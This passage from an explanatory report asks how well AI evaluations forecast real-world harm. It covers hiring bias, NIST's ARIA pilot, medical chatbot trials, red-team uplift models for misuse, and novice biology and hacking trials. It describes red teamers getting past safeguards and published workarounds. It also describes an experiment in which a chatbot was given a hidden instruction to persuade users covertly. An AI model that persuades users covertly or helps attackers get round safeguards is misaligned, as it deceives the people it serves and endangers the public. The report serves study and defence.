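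If reviewers follow the model in 90% of cases and select the same share of each group in the rest, the two-point gap shrinks only to 1.8 points, or 1,800 people per 100,000. If they follow it in half of cases, the gap shrinks to one point.

Reviewers can also add to the gap. Suppose they see only the applicants the model selected, 50,000 from one group and 48,000 from the other. They choose 20% of the first group (10,000) but 18% of the second (8,640). The second group's selection rate relative to the first's falls from 96% after the model's decision to 86% after the reviewers'. If the reviewers instead slightly favoured the second group, they would cancel out the model's bias. Testing the model alone can't show which will happen.

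### Unequal outcomes without a biased response to names

Paired tests can miss differences that appear in records of real decisions, because they keep qualifications the same, while real applicants differ in their schools, jobs and experience. Suppose an internship at a well-known company raises an applicant's chance of being selected by a model from 40% to 60%, and 30% of one group but only 20% of another have had one. The model would select 46% of the first group and 44% of the second. A test that swapped only the names would find no bias, but 2,000 fewer people would be selected from the second group per 100,000 applicants in each. Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the internship predicts who will do the job well.

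Gao and colleagues cite a study of credit markets by Fuster and colleagues (2022) with a similar lesson. Machine learning improved lending predictions but increased disparities between racial groups, because some groups benefited more than others from the better predictions. A lender that checked only whether its model responded to applicants' names could miss this effect.

Evidence from medicine shows the opposite gap, with bias in a test but none in a study closer to real use. According to Eloundou and colleagues, one study found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped descriptions of patients, while another found that ChatGPT didn't introduce or worsen racial or gender bias in the decisions of clinicians who used it. The findings don't contradict each other because the studies measured different tasks, but they show that a forecaster can't assume stereotypes in a model's writing will affect clinicians'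 decisions.

A court case may lead to closer scrutiny of a deployed hiring system. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated. The alleged bias against Black applicants and women is the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found in most recent language models. Their results can't settle the case, because they tested general-purpose models with their own prompt, not Workday's product with real applicants and employers' settings.

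## What happens when ordinary people use the system

A chatbot usually affects people through what they do with its answers, whereas screening software can reject an applicant who never sees its output. Someone with a sudden headache who asks a chatbot for advice chooses which symptoms to mention, reads the reply, believes it or doesn't, and then goes to hospital or stays home.

Red teamers skip most of these steps. A tester who wants a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose tries different wordings until it does, recognises that the answer is wrong, and records a success without taking the dose.

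People can also be harmed when the model makes no error that a judge would flag. They may leave out the symptom that matters, or pick the wrong condition from a list that includes the right one. The formula for expected harms counts only the model's failures, so it omits these cases.

### The same applications under three kinds of test

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot in which scripted testers, red teamers and ordinary users tried the same applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing television series without revealing spoilers, planning meals around a person's dietary needs, and planning trips.

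NIST's (2025) testing materials describe the three tests of the meal planner. The scripted test used eight fixed prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients, or to make the application withhold food information it should have given. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet or preferences and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

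The red team was also drawn from the public. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). They were told to cause as many violations as possible. They therefore differed from the field testers mainly in what they were trying to do.

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the three tests, and the human testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results in what it calls a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Each label or questionnaire answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. For each test, the tree summarises the numbers for each question, then combines these summaries into one score from the annotators and one from the testers. The mean of those two is the test's score. The application's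 overall score is the highest of its three test scores.

In the TV application's field test, for example, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the testers' was 5.00, which gives 4.29. That was higher than its scores in the other two tests, so 4.29 is also its overall score. NIST published three applications as examples:

| Risk score out of 10 | Trip planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
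| Scripted test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Red teaming produced the highest risk score for the trip planner, the field test for the TV application, and the scripted test for the meal planner. A developer who had run only one kind of test would have missed the highest score for two of the three applications.

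NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. The meal planner's score of 6.30 is not evidence that it is more dangerous than the trip planner. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, so small differences within a column may not mean much either.

### What the field testers' scores measured

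The scripted tests had no human testers to fill in a questionnaire, so their scores come only from annotators. Comparing the annotators' scores alone gives a different picture:

| Annotators' score out of 10 | Trip planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Field test | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

Red teaming now shows slightly more risk than the field test for all three applications. The TV application's field test had the highest combined score only because of the questionnaires, which reflected lukewarm opinions of the application rather than the failure that red teamers were trying to cause. The typical field tester gave it the middle rating for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which converts to a risk of 5.00, but strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers.

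The field test's higher score than red teaming also depends on how NIST averaged the field testers' answers. NIST used the median of the five questions, which was 5.00. If it had used the mean, 3.33, the field test's score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below red teaming's.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the meal planner did badly in the scripted test but much better with people. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, which would make the field test too reassuring. The application may handle single automated prompts poorly. The script may also not resemble how people plan meals, in which case the scripted test would overstate the problems users face. They also note that the high scores in the scripted test came from small samples.

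Some evidence from medicine suggests that users miss problems. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between chatbots, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Fifteen raters is a very small sample, but the same difficulty arises outside medicine. NIST asked its field testers whether the trip planner had told them anything untrue, and someone who didn't know that a museum had closed would have answered no.

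### Why a field test is not yet a field outcome

NIST's field testers resembled customers more than its red teamers did, but they still did assigned tasks ("Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel"). Afterwards they rated how likely they were to take the trip or cook the meal. NIST didn't record whether anybody got lost or had an allergic reaction.

The pilot was also too small to detect rare failures. The questionnaire scores for the three example applications came from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Even if all 19 field testers had been a random sample of one application's customers and none had encountered a particular failure, that failure could still have affected as many as 15% of customers.

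Data from real use can still leave out what happened to the users. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 encounters from 2025 with Symptomate, a free website that advises people on whether they need medical care. The users came of their own accord, with their own symptoms. But the records end with the care users said they intended to seek, so the records can't show who saw a doctor or whether the advice was right.

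### Medical advice with and without a person

A randomised experiment can measure what people decide after using a system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports one with 1,298 adults in the UK. The Oxford-led team collected the data between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with symptoms at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

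The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, and each person responded to at most two scenarios.

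The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the relevant conditions, from the model working alone to the participant's final answer.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
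| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Roughly a quarter of the models' success disappeared because people didn't give them the full scenario or the models responded badly to what people wrote. About half of the rest disappeared between the conversation and the final answer.

The transcripts show how this happened. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those they mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

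When the models suggested the right condition, they usually suggested wrong ones too. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

More than 65% of chatbot users failed to name any relevant condition, while a forecaster who knew only the models' own results would have expected about 5% to fail. The chatbots didn't cause all of those failures, because the control group, which had no chatbot, named a relevant condition less than half the time. Its odds of naming one were still 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. To estimate harm, forecasters need to compare a system's users with similar people who don't have it, and a red team has no such comparison group.

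Choosing what to do probably matters more for a patient's health than naming the condition, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to how well participants chose. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average. No group of participants using them exceeded 44.2%, about the same as the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

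This is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach its users, but weaker evidence about actual patients. The participants earned £2.25 each for considering invented illnesses, without the pain or fear of real ones. A sick person might describe the symptoms more carefully, or panic and leave some out. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones.

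### Simulated patients

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model to play the user. Bean and colleagues tested this method by repeating their experiment with simulated patients. They gave a model each scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and let it consult the same three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario.

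| Average accuracy | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | at most 44.2% |

The simulated patients succeeded more often than real people did, and those given the same scenario and chatbot varied much less in their choices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

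The simulated patients' accuracy in a scenario was a poor guide to real people's accuracy. For the course of action, when simulated patients' accuracy was ten percentage points higher in one scenario than in another, real people's accuracy was only about two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Developers therefore could not have corrected for the simulation's optimism just by lowering every result, because that works only if the scenarios that are hard for simulated patients are also hard for people.

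Standard exam questions were no better as a substitute. The researchers took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of people using that model got the matching scenario right.

This limits what developers can conclude from simulated conversations in general. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids part of the problem by replaying real people's messages, but it can't show whether the user would have understood the new reply or acted on it. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but the developer would first have to show that it behaves like real users.

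### Newer models

The three models in the Oxford study are now old. Bean and colleagues expected later models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but didn't know whether people would benefit.

Better models may not even give better advice about where to seek care. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no more accurate overall, though reasoning models got better at recognising when people could look after themselves. No patients took part, so the study updates only the first row of the table above.

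*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that the problem begins before the model answers, because test cases are already organised into a clear medical question, while patients bring unsorted worries and symptoms. Doctors organise these by taking a history. The paper cites an old study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66.

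It also cites Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours rather than a visit to the emergency department. When a message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, the service's advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. A patient could easily mention a relative's opinion, which a tester writing a tidy medical case would probably leave out.

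### Persuasion that has to wait for an opening

The users in the medical study had a reason to ask the chatbot about the topic being tested, but many effects depend on whether the topic comes up at all. Political persuasion is one such effect, and researchers have measured it under both conditions.

AI systems have large persuasive effects in studies where researchers arrange the conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems changed people's views more than world championship debaters and professional canvassers did. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children, which shows that the effect isn't confined to questionnaire answers. However, everyone in these experiments had agreed to have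 the conversation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade users. They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

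One group used the normal chatbot. Another used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The third group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. The other two groups had a survey conversation about autumn instead.

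The researchers treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. The open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by one point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more precise three-question scale, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 for covert persuasion.

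Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. This happened even though the study made the subject more likely to come up than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. When only a third of the group had encountered the topic after five weeks, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page.

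To separate how often people received an argument from how much effect it had, the researchers estimated the effect on people who received an argument only because of the hidden instruction. The instruction raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect by 0.51.

| Group | Effect in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
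|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.36 | 100% |
| Covert persuasion, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 9% |
| Covert persuasion, those it reached | 0.068 | 19% |
| Those it reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 39% |

Rarity therefore accounts for about a factor of two, and the arguments themselves were about five times less effective. The sentences about basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The covert arguments were also asides in conversations about something else.

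Timing seems to matter too. The final survey asked for people's views immediately after the open conversation, while a covert argument might have come weeks earlier. The bottom row of the table suggests that recent arguments had more effect. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people who had just discussed economics may differ from the rest. In a separate test, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.10.

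The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments received more than twice as many as the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect was building up over time.

A forecaster who knew about the 21-point effect and the share of users reached could multiply them and predict an effect of 21 × 0.51, or about 11 points. The best estimate of the actual effect is one point. The prediction would be right only if a passing remark persuaded people as well as a whole conversation does. Reweighting a red team's findings by topic can cause the same kind of error.

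Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), published a week before the experiment, argued that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. The experiment supports this for one kind of campaign, but it doesn't show that AI persuasion is harmless. The instruction was deliberately restrained, participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the researchers didn't train the model to be more persuasive. But opinions on a more controversial issue would probably have been harder to influence. A true effect of one point would still be enough to decide a close election.

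A company that pushed harder would also risk users noticing. Even this subtle version made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Effects that build up slowly

Eight weeks is long for an AI test, but some effects take longer or fall on people who never use the system. Greenberg and colleagues cite a framework by Weidinger and colleagues that calls these systemic effects and separates them from a model's capabilities and its interactions with people. NIST didn't cover them in its pilot, but its *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions workforce effects as something the programme might examine later.

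Users' habits can change the risk even if the model stays the same. During the first four weeks of the persuasion study, before any covert arguments, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't measure whether people also checked its answers less. Suppose they do check less, and filters and alert users together catch half of a chatbot's failures at first but only 20% after a year. If the chatbot fails 200 times a week, a test of first-time users would show 100 failures getting through, but after a year 160 would get through, and harm would be 60% higher.

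The change could also go the other way, as people learn which questions a chatbot answers badly or what they need to tell it. Researchers can follow the same users over time to find out. *More than Decision Support* (2026) used diaries in which patients supplied their chatbot conversations, summarised what their doctors had told them and compared the two. Such diaries can reveal new habits, but not what the same patients would have done without the chatbot.

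Effects on institutions are harder to detect because they also reach people in the control group. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbots made people seek more urgent care, but recommended watching for this in case unnecessary requests overwhelm health services. Suppose a chatbot led an extra 2% of a million people with minor illnesses to book an appointment. The 20,000 extra appointments would lengthen the wait for everyone, including patients who had never used the chatbot. A trial that randomly gave the chatbot to half of a clinic's patients would show no difference in waiting times, since both halves would share the same queue.

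Researchers could detect the longer waits by introducing the chatbot in some towns before others and comparing whole clinics. A health service can do this with a chatbot it controls, but not with one that anybody can already open on their phone.

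## From red-team effort to expected misuse

Unlike the patients and voters in those studies, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime is trying to make it fail, so forecasting misuse requires a different method. To forecast an accidental failure, a developer can multiply how often a situation arises by how often the model fails in it. But a person misusing the model picks the situation, tries something else if the model refuses, and may tell others what worked.

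Past conversations are therefore a poor guide to future misuse. Suppose a million curious people try to get around a new safeguard, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a way, so about ten succeed. If one of them publishes the method, anyone who wants to cause harm can use it, even though it appeared in no earlier conversation. Extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness, as described earlier.

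A red team can still measure how much effort a safeguard adds for an attacker. Companies already rely on that added effort when they release their strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

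An attack success rate doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes three weeks can both end up with a rate of 100% if the attacker is patient enough. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead proposes limiting the number of strategies and the turns per strategy, and measuring the chance that an attacker succeeds within those limits.

### A paid red team in place of novices

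*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published method for estimating expected harm from attackers' effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. In the paper, a novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt is more than two weeks of work towards the harm.

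Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get useful answers from the assistant with its safeguards on. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant's answer without safeguards) and records how long each red teamer spent getting around the safeguards. This gives one curve per red teamer, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

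The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a penalty to their time, because actual bans would keep interrupting the exercise. A separate red team measures how large that penalty should be.

The measured time is a cautious estimate only if real novices would need at least as long. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire people with a record of defeating safeguards and pay them large sums for succeeding. The testers should know at least as much about the system as a novice could, and they shouldn't own shares in the company, because owning shares might make them prefer a reassuring result. The developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' requests, apart from the routine fixes the live product would get. Otherwise the safeguards might work better against these testers than against anyone else.

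Some of the conditions concern the test rather than the testers. The requests have to be representative, the safeguards can't be stronger than those in the released product, and the model has to behave as it would with customers.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a criminal might put in much more effort than the team does. It also advises keeping the team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

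For these reasons, a single tester is a conservative stand-in for a single novice, but twenty testers can't stand in for the million people in the example above, any of whom could find a workaround and share it with every novice. Clymer and colleagues recognise this, and the developer they describe keeps its red team working after release and lets it use workarounds that other people have published.

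### Turning time into expected harm

The time that testers spend is one input to what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates the harm that the assistant adds to what would have happened anyway:

uplift = *R*(protected assistant) − *R*(no assistant)

Each *R* is the expected harm per year,

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. (The paper's formula for the no-assistant case contains the unprotected assistant's success curve, which must be a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

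Specialists estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and the success curve without AI. They estimate the curve for the unprotected assistant with the help of tests of its abilities. The red team's results then turn that curve into one for the protected assistant:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is how many requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The novice makes the same progress as without safeguards but takes longer. The developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below a threshold set in advance, such as a number of expected deaths per year.

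The numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 novices attempt a harmful act, and each makes one request a day if nothing stops them. The red team finds that the safeguards add two days to each request, so a novice gets as much done in three days with the protected assistant as in one day with the unprotected one. A novice has no chance of success after only ten days with the unprotected assistant.

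| Days before giving up | Novices | Success without AI | Success, unprotected assistant | Success, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 270 | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 1.72 | 0.26 |

The protected assistant adds 0.13 successes a year, or about one every eight years. If the threshold is 0.2 a year, the developer can release it.

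Suppose somebody publishes a workaround that removes the two extra days. The protected assistant then becomes as useful to novices as the unprotected one, and the uplift rises to 1.59 successes a year. That is twelve times the forecast and eight times the threshold, even though the red team measured the original safeguards correctly.

### Updating the estimate after release

Because of this risk, the developer in the safety case recalculates the uplift throughout the assistant's deployment. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

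Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated a deployment in which a workaround for every request suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to make progress. A month would be far too long if a few requests could cause serious harm within days. They leave such threats to future work.

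Developers also change safeguards for commercial reasons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still blocked areas such as virology. The change doesn't necessarily make dangerous answers easier to get, but the developer can't assume that the red team's old measurements still apply.

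### From a harmful answer to a completed act

Evading a safeguard does little for a novice who can't use the answer. The uplift model accounts for this in its success curves, which are the hardest part of the model to measure because nobody can run a trial of real attacks.

Test scores alone are weak evidence of expected misuse. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such knowledge in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment.

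The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that usually block dangerous biology questions. The trial therefore compared two of the uplift model's curves, no AI and an unprotected assistant, at one point in time.

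Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The difference was not statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a large effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Successes were rarer than planned, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

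Other results favoured AI. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers built this model after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

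The trial could overstate what a novice can do because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It could also understate what a novice can do, since a determined person might work for longer than eight weeks or get better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

### Why the mid-2025 result may not last

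If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models might not help them much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. It examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for a DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 completed the task, which pointed to poor laboratory skills. But many had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

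Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If the models had directed all of them to the right materials and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who identified the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

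Developers' own assessments have changed too. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This judgement is based on tests and is not an estimate of how many novices would succeed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

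Studies that score people's answers or written plans find much larger effects than studies that score completed laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus. Using either figure to forecast the improvement in completed laboratory work would give an estimate well above the top of Hong and colleagues' confidence interval.

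Zhang and colleagues also asked participants about safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. This suggests that the safeguards on some 2025 models barely delayed their users, as in the example with the published workaround.

### A trial with hacking tasks

The institute also commissioned a hacking trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026 and reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They asked 157 participants, half of whom used AI, to carry out three practice attacks from start to finish. Most differences in completion were not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technically trained participants.

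AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, AI could also increase the number of attempts, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed in their uplift model. They assume that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. If the protected assistant in the invented example encouraged another 100 equally persistent novices to try, the expected successes would double from 0.26 to 0.52, while the expected successes without AI would stay at 0.13. The uplift would triple from 0.13 to 0.39 and exceed the threshold.

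### How well experts estimate the missing numbers

Without measurements, developers have to ask experts, and Hong and colleagues' trial offered a rare chance to check the experts' answers. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results were known, for the paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

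| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the AI group was five times the actual result, and the virologists' forecast was nearly eight times the actual result. There were only 17 virologists, so the exact size of their overestimate is uncertain, but a developer building an uplift model would naturally consult people like them.

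The forecasters overestimated success both with and without AI. The first error makes a safety case more cautious, but the second makes it less cautious, because the model subtracts the estimate of success without AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how laboratory skill affects the risk of disaster. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk, an estimate no experiment can check.

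### The misuse that companies report

Clymer and colleagues' red team gathers answers that would help a lone novice. Much of the misuse that companies have caught is different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. Hacking, influence campaigns and surveillance take up more than 100 pages of the report, and biology takes up ten. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the page counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

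One of the biology cases doesn't look like the work of a novice either. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. People who apply for scientific funding are usually trained researchers with access to a laboratory, so their success curves would start much higher than those of the students in the trial.

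In most of the reported operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work itself, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two thirds of them had used AI to build attack tools. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk users in how well they orchestrate AI, rather than in technical skill.

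Someone running many agents at once gains a great deal from making more requests, but the uplift model also assumes that a novice makes a fixed number a day and gains nothing from making more. For this kind of misuse, a red team would do better to measure how much of an operation the agents complete before the developer stops them.

These reports can't supply the number of attempts for a forecast because they include only misuse that Anthropic noticed on its own service. A rise in bans could reflect more misuse or better detection. The press and law-firm accounts repeat the company's figures, so they aren't independent confirmation. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that would link AI misuse to malicious activity online.

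### Has research closed the gap?

Google DeepMind wrote in an April 2025 paper that red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". The following month, Clymer and colleagues published a way to relate this difficulty to overall risk. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they apply it to a hypothetical developer.

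Two papers from December 2025 address some of those parameters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sets out nine hacking scenarios and uses past cases, intelligence on attackers and expert review to estimate their risk without AI. Nine specialists then estimated how much AI would add to that risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the kind of question these specialists answer: if a given task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that model to develop a certain type of malware?

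This method starts from what a model can do, so it could help estimate the success curve for an unprotected assistant. A developer would still need a red team to measure the delay that safeguards add. Researchers now have a way to do the calculation, but many of the inputs are still expert guesses, and Parry and colleagues showed how inaccurate such guesses can be.

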